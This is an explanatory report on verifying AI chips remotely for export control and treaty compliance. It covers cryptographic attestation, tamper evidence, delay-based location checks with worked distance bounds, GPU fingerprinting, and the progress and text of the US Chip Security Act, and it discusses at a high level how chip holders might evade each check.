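# On-Chip Verification for Compute Governance: Technical Feasibility and Evasion Risks

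## What on-chip verification has to prove, and against whom

On-chip verification is a family of proposals for checking AI chips remotely. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are data-centre processors built to train and run AI models. Under the proposals, a chip would send signed evidence of its identity, its location, its physical condition or the work it has done, and a regulator or foreign government could check that evidence without visiting the building. The proposals are part of compute governance, the effort to govern AI by controlling or monitoring the chips it runs on. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for targeting chips: large training runs need physical facilities that draw a lot of power, sellers can withhold chips from particular buyers, and the amount of computation can be counted.

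The idea took its present form in January 2024, when Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers introduced the phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms" in *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They saw export control as the near-term use and international agreements as a later one. They pointed out that much of the technology already existed. Apple uses it to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses it to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But they warned that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. They estimated that the remaining work would take between 18 months and four years.

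### Export enforcement and mutual verification

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls apply mostly at the moment of sale, when the exporter checks the buyer against the Entity List, the government's list of blacklisted organisations. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. Once the chips have been exported, officials have no reliable way to learn where they are running. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a way to close this gap.

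Inspection visits are expensive, and a determined host can fake what inspectors see. In 2026, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro filled a facility with non-working replica servers, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already shipped to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts the case and recommends that inspectors confirm the stickers by having a powered-on chip identify itself cryptographically. It also notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, so it favours checks that private firms can carry out without a large increase in government staff.

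Mutual verification is meant for rival states that might agree to limit some kind of AI development, where each would hesitate to keep to the limit unless it could see that the other did. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the US and Chinese governments would check each other's compliance with such a deal. Each government would be both prover (the party that must show it complies) and verifier (the party that checks).

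The same hardware could serve both export enforcement and treaty verification, but treaty verification is more demanding. An American export official can work with the chip's American designer. A Chinese official checking American data centres would have to rule out a back door planted at the design office or the factory, which is why Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of on-chip methods. A treaty check must also avoid exposing secrets such as a trained model's numerical weights. The standard of success is higher too. Avellar and Grunewald accept a mechanism that makes evasion harder, while Scher and Thiergart want violations to become harder by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

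Access is easier to get in mutual verification, because a treaty party has agreed to be checked and wants to look compliant even while it cheats. A post on the forum LessWrong, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, models such a party as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who cheats only if the cheating is likely to stay hidden. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cheater's loss if caught and *B* the benefit of cheating, cheating is no longer worthwhile once *p* × *C* exceeds *B*. For a buyer who already has smuggled chips running in a country that will not prosecute, *C* is close to zero, so even certain detection would not deter the buyer.

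### Five claims

A government that wants to "verify" its rival's or its customer's chips may want any of five things established:

1. Identity: this is chip X.
2. Location: it is near place Y.
3. Integrity: nobody has opened it.
4. Use: it ran workload Z.
5. Completeness: there are no other chips.

Several of these depend on one another. A prompt reply from Singapore is not evidence of a chip's location if another device in Singapore sent it, so proving location requires proving identity. Proving identity in turn requires proving integrity, because a chip usually proves its identity with a secret number stored inside it, and a laboratory that extracts the number can use it to make another device impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart treat protecting that number as the main security problem for remote location checks. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose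 avoiding this problem by recognising each chip from its hardware characteristics. They report re-identification accuracy of up to 100%, though only in small-scale tests.

Completeness, the claim that a state has declared all its chips, differs from the other claims because it concerns chips that send the verifier no replies. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips and secretly runs another 10,000 in a converted warehouse. Every declared chip responds correctly from the right place, with its seals unbroken and an accurate record of permitted work. The claims about identity, location, integrity and use are then true for every chip the verifier knows of, but the completeness claim is false.

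Baker and colleagues build their framework around this division, separating checks on declared computation from the search for undeclared computation. They divide that search into finding hidden work in known data centres and finding hidden data centres. A rational cheat takes the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole arrangement is roughly as strong as its weakest check. If usage records would expose a violation 99 times in 100 but a search would find a hidden data centre only one time in ten, a cheating state would build a hidden data centre and face a one in ten chance of detection. Improving the other checks would not raise that chance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for gathering raw evidence of how a cluster uses its chips, places undeclared computing resources "fully outside" its scope.

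Baker and colleagues describe one way a chip's own hardware could help with completeness. A chip might throttle itself unless it regularly received fresh permission to run, so a hidden data center full of such chips would soon become useless. The verifier would still have to find every chip factory, to make sure that new chips had this mechanism, and perhaps track down older chips without it. For that, the verifier would need satellite images and other ordinary means of detection.

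### One challenge and one reply

Suppose a verifier in Washington wants to know whether chip X, an H100 sold to a firm in Malaysia, is at the other end of a network connection. At manufacture, Nvidia fused a secret number, the device key *k*, into the chip. It has a matching public key *K*, and it is not feasible to compute *k* from *K*. The chip can use *k* to compute a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*) on any message *m*. Anyone with *K* can then run Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *k* signed exactly that message. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine device.

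The chip boots from its root of trust, the hardware and first code on which all its later security claims depend. In the H100's generation and the next, the root of trust is a dedicated security processor that boots from read-only memory, as the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains. The processor checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip, before running it, and that piece then checks the one after it. According to Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the chip is meant to run only unaltered firmware that Nvidia has signed.

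The verifier now sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, to stop the owner from replaying an earlier valid reply. The chip gathers measurements of the software it has loaded, which are short digests that change if the software changes, and signs them together with the nonce. The verifier follows the accompanying certificate up a chain that ends, as Nvidia specifies, at the company's own certificate authority. It then checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values that genuine software should produce. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the exchange in this order. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of the output, including the nonce, the hardware model, a device identifier and whether secure boot was on.

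A signed statement of this kind, about a device's identity, software or state, is called an attestation. This one shows that something holding chip X's key replied after the verifier sent the nonce and, if the hardware is intact, that the chip started with approved software. It does not show where the chip is, and the verifier would have to time the reply to learn about that. It also does not identify a training run, because the measurements cover the chip's firmware and driver but not the customer's program. Nor can it prove that the hardware is intact, because someone who had copied the key could produce a valid reply on another machine.

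Some devices keep their signing key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that stores keys and records what software a computer started. Nvidia fits one in its network-switch trays. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. The H100 has one, which works with an enclave on the server's main processor. Data passing between the two is encrypted.

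Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who wanted to run private data on rented machines. The expected attacker was a prying operator or another tenant, rarely one with a laboratory. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that current enclaves depend on the manufacturer being honest and the people who hold the hardware not tampering with it. In compute governance, the holder is the party under suspicion, and researchers have already broken several commercial enclaves. Outsiders also struggle to check the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the H100's protections work from scattered sources because public specifications were lacking. An American export official could ask Nvidia for the details, but a rival state would have little reason to believe the answer.

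### Why tamper evidence needs inspectors

Tamper-resistant hardware blocks interference or destroys what the intruder wants, for example by erasing the key. Tamper-evident hardware may let the intruder in, but it leaves a trace that an inspector can find by physically examining the hardware. CNAS considers tamper evidence the more attainable goal, and adequate where occasional physical inspections are possible. It sees full tamper-proofing as the way to reduce the need for inspections.

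Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a state has tampered with one chip in every hundred, an inspector who examines 300 chips chosen at random will find at least one altered chip with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That figure assumes that tampering always leaves a visible trace and that the sample is drawn from a complete list, since chips the state never declared cannot be selected. Scher and Thiergart add that tamper-evident chips help detect violators but do not prevent violations, so some penalty has to follow the discovery.

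### A smuggling firm, a large company and a state

The value of these guarantees depends on who holds the chip. Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers: commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors, and nation states.

A smuggling firm makes its money by reselling chips, and it relies mainly on false papers, shell companies and dummy servers. If it attacks the technology at all, it resembles Ansari's commercial actors, who mostly use logical attacks such as altering firmware where secure boot is weak or exploiting flaws in the code that checks a licence. Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle counter these attacks. Classing smugglers with commercial actors slightly understates the threat, since a smuggler in a permissive country can hire more skilled attackers.

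A large company has no tier of its own. It has the same motives as the commercial tier, to escape costs and reporting duties, but its engineers and equipment are comparable to those of well-resourced non-state actors. At that level, physical attacks become realistic, including ones that infer a key from a chip's power use, and the tools are sold commercially. The company is restrained because courts can reach its licences, contracts and executives, and a fairly weak check may be enough for an owner who badly fears getting caught.

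A state can have physical possession of the chips, semiconductor laboratories, years to work and spare chips to destroy while it learns. It can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits. Scher and Thiergart assume that it might spend billions of dollars on subverting verification. Ansari concludes that hardware need only make cheating more expensive than compliance for the two lower tiers, but that for states it should leave evidence inspectors can later detect, as nuclear safeguards aim to do. That standard is sensible for a state that has joined a treaty, but it does little against one that takes in smuggled chips, admits no inspectors and does not care whether others know.

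### Breaking one chip and breaking a product line

An attack on *N* chips costs roughly *F* + *cN*, where *F* is the cost of developing the method and *c* is the cost of applying it to each chip. When an attacker must open every chip separately, *c* is high. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as using thousands of chips for months, but one extracted key lets an attacker impersonate only one chip, and the verifier can revoke that chip's certificate once it notices. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. That may be too confident, because Ansari doesn't estimate the cost per chip. A budget of $1 billion spread over 10,000 chips would allow $100,000 for each, more than three times the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues use as the price of an H100.

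A break that works across a product line brings *c* close to zero. It might come from a flaw in the start-up code that every chip of a model shares, or from a back door inserted during design, manufacture or packaging. Ansari regards the back door as the more serious threat from states. Such a break can be expensive for the defender to fix, because manufacturers can repair some firmware remotely but usually cannot repair hardware that has left the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

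## Locating a chip by signal delay

Delay-based location verification, or ping-based verification, tests where exported chips are by timing their replies to messages. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a few milliseconds must be within a few hundred kilometres of the sender. In their 2024 paper for IAPS, Brass and Aarne set out the version that most later proposals follow. They distinguish between finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world, which is hard, and confirming that a chip is outside a forbidden country, which is easier. Export enforcement mostly needs the easier check.

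### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

A satellite receiver calculates its own position, typically to within 3 to 100 metres, and the verifier has to trust what it reports. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and Brass and Aarne cite researchers who built a device to fake them for about $200. In another demonstration, a University of Texas at Austin team steered an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting anything wrong. Satellite signals are also hard to receive in data centres, where metal and radio interference obstruct them, and AI chips have no antenna. Receivers that resist spoofing need extra hardware, and armed forces reserve the encrypted signals for their own use.

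An internet address is also an unreliable guide to location. Commercial databases match addresses to places, but a virtual private network (VPN) replaces the address with that of a relay elsewhere. Lists of nearby wifi routers and phone masts can also be faked, which one researcher did for less than $120. Brass and Aarne think such methods would be adequate for a closely supervised company that strongly fears getting caught, but not for an owner with even a moderate incentive to cheat. Signal timing is much less precise, with a resolution of roughly 10 to 1,000 km depending on the method. However, the verifier makes the measurement, so the owner cannot falsify it just by reporting a different place.

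### From landmark to decision

An unsigned IAPS implementation document, drawing on interviews with seven professors, fills in steps that the 2024 paper left open. The verifier first rents or installs landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. These should be in data centres with direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use, because every detour between a landmark and a chip adds delay that the verifier could mistake for distance.

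The landmarks then calibrate by pinging one another. The distance between each pair is known, so each pair gives one example of how long a message takes to travel a given distance. The document follows a 2024 method by Sheng and colleagues, which fits a curve so that about 95% of the examples fall below it. For any delay, the curve gives a distance that ordinary connections seldom exceed. The landmarks have to repeat the calibration regularly because networks change.

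The owner has to open the firewall, since standard security settings block outside pings. The chip connects to one landmark and presents the certificate it received at manufacture. That landmark passes the chip's network address to others near its claimed location. Each landmark sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with its device key, and the landmark measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the signed reply. The measurement doesn't use the chip's own clock, so the owner gains nothing by altering it. Most AI chips cannot run this exchange alone, so the server's main processor handles the network traffic. The document requires that this processor only relay the chip's signed messages and be unable to produce them.

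Each landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result. Congestion can only add delay, so the minimum is the best estimate of pure travel time. The system converts the times into distances and compares them with where the chip should be. The document proposes flagging a chip only when suspicious readings persist over hours or days, and having analysts study the network route before anyone opens an investigation.

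*5G CATS* (2026) points out that internet landmark schemes only report whether a chip is inside the authorised region. A report that a chip is outside it has no effect until an exporter, regulator or inspector acts on it. *5G CATS* is a rival proposal that would use mobile networks and build enforcement into dedicated hardware.

The scheme looks cheap. Brass and Aarne expect that covering the world would take several dozen landmarks at most and cost less than $1 million in total over several years. They tentatively estimate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so 36 servers would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years. The upper figure leaves little for firmware development or investigators, so the estimate is better read as covering the network, not an enforcement programme. Avellar and Grunewald say that manufacturers could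 add the function to chips through a firmware update. Ansari also rates the software version as feasible in the near term, but thinks a version with strong tamper resistance still needs research and development.

### The distance bound

Let *t* be the round-trip time that the landmark measures, *p* the time the chip spends computing its signature, and *v* the speed of the signal. The signal covers the distance *d* twice, so

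*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to at most 100 km of distance. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 km.

If the verifier subtracts too much processing time, it will underestimate how far away the chip could be. Subtracting 2 ms for a signature that took the chip only 1 ms makes the bound 100 km too small in fibre, so the chip could be outside the circle meant to contain it. A cautious verifier subtracts only the shortest possible signing time, or nothing at all.

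Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur challenges a chip whose owner says it is in Johor, at the southern end of the Malay Peninsula. The nearest part of mainland China, in southern Yunnan, is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur. A signal takes at least 20 ms to travel there and back through fibre, or 13.3 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. A correctly signed reply in less than 13.3 ms therefore rules out mainland China, whatever equipment the owner has. A reply in 15 ms rules it out only if the signal travelled through fibre. The island province of Hainan is slightly closer, at about 1,870 km, so ruling it out too lowers the limits to 18.7 ms for fibre and 12.5 ms for a vacuum.

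A chip that really is in Johor, about 300 km from the landmark, should pass easily. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) cites an estimate that internet traffic covers distance at about four-ninths of the speed of light, or 133 km per millisecond, after delays from detours and equipment. At that speed the round trip would take about 4.5 ms. In that time, however, a signal in fibre could travel 450 km each way, and Singapore is only about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur. The measurement would therefore rule out China but would not confirm that the chip is in Malaysia.

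### Fast replies and slow replies

A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. When delay is measured from a single landmark, adding to it can only make the chip look farther away. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close. A slow reply could result from distance, a busy network, an indirect route or deliberate delay by the owner.

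Packets often take indirect routes. Brass and Aarne traced one from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km to cover a direct distance of 7,500 km. They also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. At 100 km per millisecond, 356 ms allows a distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow doesn't rule out any location.

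The rule therefore has to put the burden of proof on the owner. Brass and Aarne propose a hard limit on reply delay, beyond which the verifier treats the chip as possibly being in a restricted country. Without this limit, a dishonest owner could delay every reply, and the verifier could never rule out that the chip was in a permitted country such as Malaysia.

Combining several landmarks into a best guess of the chip's position weakens this protection, because slowing some replies more than others can shift the guess. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which added delay moved the estimated location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. This is a good reason to test only whether the chip could be in a forbidden country, rather than estimate its position.

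Owners can also try to send signals faster than the verifier assumes. Dark fibre, which is spare optical cable that customers can lease for private use, avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Brass and Aarne put the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland. An intelligence service or a large company could easily afford that, and many already have such lines. Brass and Aarne note that the academic literature mostly assumes adversaries will not use them.

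A private line can beat the 95% calibration curve, which describes ordinary connections, but not the fibre bound of 100 km per millisecond, because light travels no faster in a private cable than in a public one. Beating the fibre bound would take radio or laser links. Brass and Aarne expect this to be far more difficult, partly because converting the signal at each end takes time. A verifier worried about such links can use the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, to calculate the bound.

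### Landmark placement and false positives

The 2024 paper illustrates the test with real ping times and two hypothetical chips bought by a Japanese company. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. One chip is in Tokyo, where the average one-way time to Osaka is 4.665 ms. At the speed of signals in fibre, that chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. The company has resold the other chip to a buyer in Shanghai, where the one-way time is 24.24 ms, so it could be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka. That range reaches well into China, so the verifier cannot rule out that the chip is there and has grounds to investigate. The range also covers all of Japan, so the reading alone is not evidence of smuggling.

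The Tokyo result depends on assuming fibre speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could travel 1,400 km in the same 4.665 ms. The test could then not rule out Shanghai, which is about 1,370 km from Osaka, so an honest chip in Tokyo would fail. This stricter bound is the only one that nobody can cheat by speeding up the signal. After experimenting with real ping times, Brass and Aarne estimated that it might produce false positives, failing chips that are where they should be, in more than half of cases, even for chips relatively close to a landmark.

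The remedy is to put landmarks closer to the chips. Let *B* be the distance from a landmark to the nearest forbidden territory, *u* the effective speed of real traffic, and *v* the maximum signal speed the test assumes. Ignoring processing time, an honest chip at distance *d* replies in 2*d*/*u*, and the test allows 2*B*/*v*, so the chip passes if *d* is less than *B* × *u*/*v*. If *u* is 133 km per millisecond, chips can pass out to two-thirds of *B* under the fibre bound and four-ninths of *B* under the vacuum bound. For a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, where *B* is 2,000 km, these limits are about 1,330 km and 890 km, and either covers the Malay Peninsula.

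Seoul is much harder. China is about 390 km away, so under the fibre bound a landmark in Seoul could clear chips only out to about 260 km, and Busan is about 325 km away. Excluding China would require a round trip of less than 3.9 ms, but Microsoft's latency figures for mid-2024 put the median between its Seoul and Busan data-centre regions at about 10 ms. An honest chip in Busan would routinely fail unless Busan had its own landmark. Excluding North Korea from Seoul is nearly impossible because the border is about 38 km away. The whole exchange would have to finish within 0.38 ms, and the chip might need longer than that just to compute its signature.

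Brass and Aarne accordingly suggest a few landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, and one for each major city or subregion in East Asia and in parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. The later IAPS document recommends especially dense coverage in Taiwan and South Korea. It also cites experiments that located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. Those experiments attempted the harder task of finding a position, but sites near a border need similar precision. "Several dozen" landmarks may be enough for places like Malaysia, but will probably be too few if many chips are in South Korea or Taiwan.

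Landmarks inside China would locate chips there more precisely, but Chinese agents could reach them. Brass and Aarne cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Checking compliance with export controls does not require landmarks in China, since the verifier only has to confirm that chips are in permitted countries.

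### Client Presence Verification

The most detailed published error rates come from Client Presence Verification (CPV), a system for ordinary internet users. Abdou and colleagues designed it for services such as online voting, gambling and video streaming, where a user may lie about being in a permitted region. CPV uses three servers around the claimed location to test whether the user's device is inside the triangle they form.

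Lines from a point inside a triangle to its corners divide it into three smaller triangles whose areas add up to the area of the whole. If the point is outside, the three areas add up to more. CPV estimates the side lengths from signal delays, calculates the areas and counts a round as a pass if the excess is small. It repeats the measurement and accepts the claim if enough rounds pass.

Halving the round-trip time would give poor estimates of the sides, because traffic often takes longer in one direction. Between two servers about 950 km apart, the median delay was 30 ms one way and 16 ms the other. In CPV, each server sends the device a signed timestamp, which the device forwards to all three servers. The servers compare the arrival times to estimate the delay in the faster direction of each connection, which should be the better guide to distance.

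In April 2013 the team tried this on 80 computers in the United States and Canada that belonged to PlanetLab, a research network. They drew 34 triangles, the smallest about the size of Maryland and the largest about the size of Spain. Computers inside a triangle made 146 honest claims to be there, and computers outside made 2,301 false ones. When the team left out honest computers close to a triangle's edge, CPV wrongly rejected 2% of honest claims and accepted 1% of false ones. With them included, the rates rose to about 12 to 13% and 7 to 9%. CPV caught false claims more reliably when they came from farther away, rejecting 97% of those from computers more than 200 km from the place they claimed.

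The error rates would probably be higher for computers not used in the tuning, because the team chose the best acceptance settings for each triangle knowing where every computer was, then reported the errors at those settings. The false claimants also did not tamper with their delays. Abdou and colleagues addressed tampering by proving that added delay cannot move an outside point into the triangle. The proof assumes that the adversary cannot speed up the traffic, which is reasonable for someone evading a streaming service's regional limits but less so for a state with its own cables.

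Even a low false-positive rate matters when most chips are compliant. Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 have been smuggled into China. A 2% rate would flag 1,980 compliant chips, about twice the number of smuggled ones, and a 12% rate would flag 11,880. The workload would be lighter than these figures suggest, because chips in one data centre share a network connection and would tend to fail together, so one visit could clear thousands of them. Repeating the ping would not clear them if they failed because their connection always takes a roundabout route.

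### H100 demonstrations and CSET's comparison

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a demonstration of the method on Nvidia H100s. The public record of that work is limited and does not appear to include the distances, reply times or error rate. A demonstration shows that an existing chip can take part in this kind of timed exchange, but not how often chips at their declared locations would fail the test across hundreds of data centres.

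The broadest comparison of methods appeared in October 2026 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote it, and Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. They reviewed five categories of method:

1. physical inspections
2. mail-in inspections
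3. video inspections
4. inventory management tools
5. geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based checks

According to CSET, an effective method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The cheap spoofing demonstrations that Brass and Aarne collected also suggest that GPS and network-based estimates are insecure. CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks, also leaves the choice of technique open.

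The CSET team compared the two surviving methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The result is strong but not very surprising, since an inspector has to travel to every site and an extra ping costs almost nothing. It also comes from a simulation, and only a deployment could measure the detection rate a ping-based system would achieve against smugglers who know about it.

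Feldgoise nonetheless says that ping-based checks have serious limitations. CSET puts their precision at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China but too coarse to show which side of a nearby border a data centre is on. The checks also give investigators leads but do not themselves stop shipments. They should raise smugglers' costs, since evading them would take money, but Feldgoise considers the amount of smuggling this would deter unknowable. CSET therefore wants physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious readings. A visit can establish where a chip is when a slow reply leaves its location unclear.

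### If the key can leave the chip

This method works only if the device key cannot leave the chip, since any other device with the key could send the timed reply. Brass and Aarne state this assumption and leave most of the cryptographic design to later work. The test would still apply in full to a smuggling firm that has no laboratory to extract the key.

A 2009 theorem shows how much locating a chip by signal delay depends on the chip's secret key. *Position Based Cryptography*, by Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky, proves that if a party has no secret key or other credential to identify it, no protocol in the standard model can securely verify its position against several colluding provers. This holds even if none of the colluders is at the claimed position and all have limited computing power. Adding verifiers or choosing stronger cryptography does not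 help. The paper also shows that secure positioning is possible under the added assumption that colluders can store or retrieve only a limited part of a very large message.

Quantum signals offer another way around the theorem, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used entangled photons to confirm that a party was where it claimed to be. Quantum protocols still have to assume that colluders share only limited entanglement, because theoretical work has shown that colluders with enough of it can defeat them. An AI chip on an ordinary network connection also cannot exchange quantum signals.

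Tee and Happel would replace the stored key with fingerprints that come from tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same model. In their program, many parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from one chip to the next. The program takes a seed, a number that changes the details of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before sale, the manufacturer would record every chip's fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a landmark would send a seed it had not used before, so that the owner could not replay an old answer. It would then time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the record.

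Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. Using eight runs per chip and seed as the record and the other two as tests, they matched a single fingerprint to the right chip 98.8% of the time. Their best result was 100%, from taking the better match from a pair of runs, with a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 98.5%. Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of 100,000, and they say that a larger population would probably need more fingerprints per chip. They have not yet established whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age, are moved or run at different temperatures.

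The experiment tested only identification, not location. Combining the two will be difficult, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and the distance bound works in milliseconds. If the running time varies by 1%, the uncertainty is 29 ms, or 2,900 km in fibre, which is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to China. Keeping the error below 100 km would require a running time that is predictable to about one part in 2,900. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and add that an owner who made the program run faster could use the time saved to hide a longer signal journey. They also note that security depends on nobody being able to simulate a chip well enough to answer without it.

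The suggested defence is to develop many different fingerprinting programs and keep some of them secret, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones could not be sure of passing the next challenge. Each program would need its own reference readings from every chip before sale. Recording enough readings to use one fresh seed a day for five years, with eight runs per seed as in the experiment, would take about 12 hours per chip for each program. Chips already exported have no such readings on file, so the verifier would have to get the chips back or trust their owners to collect the readings.

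## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification a condition of exporting AI chips from the United States. As of 5 December 2026, it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The Act would allow audits and company certifications as alternatives to signal-delay checks, so an exporter might comply without on-chip location verification.

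### From May 2025 to December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later, and the U.S. Congress record lists seven co-sponsors from both parties. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, presents the bill as a response to large-scale smuggling. That August, Huizenga drafted an amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), to attach the act to the year's defence bill, but the measure was still pending the following spring.

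The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 by a vote of 42–0 (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). Chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July the bill was on course to be added to the Senate's defence bill along with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. In September Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the defence bill's China chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*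 (Mills, 2026).

The last obstacle inside Congress was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and that the defence package could appear within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the prospects are good but not certain. Faisal notes that a year earlier, Nvidia had the White House's support when it lobbied against including the Gain AI Act, a comparable proposal.

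### What the text requires

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a draft dated 28 June, gives the requirements in full, though negotiators may have changed them since. It covers products under export classifications 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, and related and equivalent items, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It exempts ordinary central processors, network-switch chips and any chip inside the United States.

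The Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that the Secretary names. The draft lists four kinds of mechanism, joined by "or":

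1. periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
2. periodic company statements that all the chips are accounted for
3. ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
4. any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The company statements that the draft calls "attestations" are certifications by people, not messages signed by a chip. They are conditional on an American company or its subsidiary keeping continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Microsoft could probably meet that condition for a data centre it runs in Malaysia, but Nvidia could not for chips it had sold to a Malaysian cloud firm. The draft also lets the Secretary accept statements from other entities judged reliable, but does not make clear how the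 control condition would apply to them.

Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the options, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to issue a final rule. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027, though Commerce could move faster.

The original bill set shorter deadlines than the text that the House committee approved in March. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the two versions and suspects that industry pressure explains the difference. Huizenga's June draft loosened the terms further.

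| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | within 180 days | within one year | within one year |
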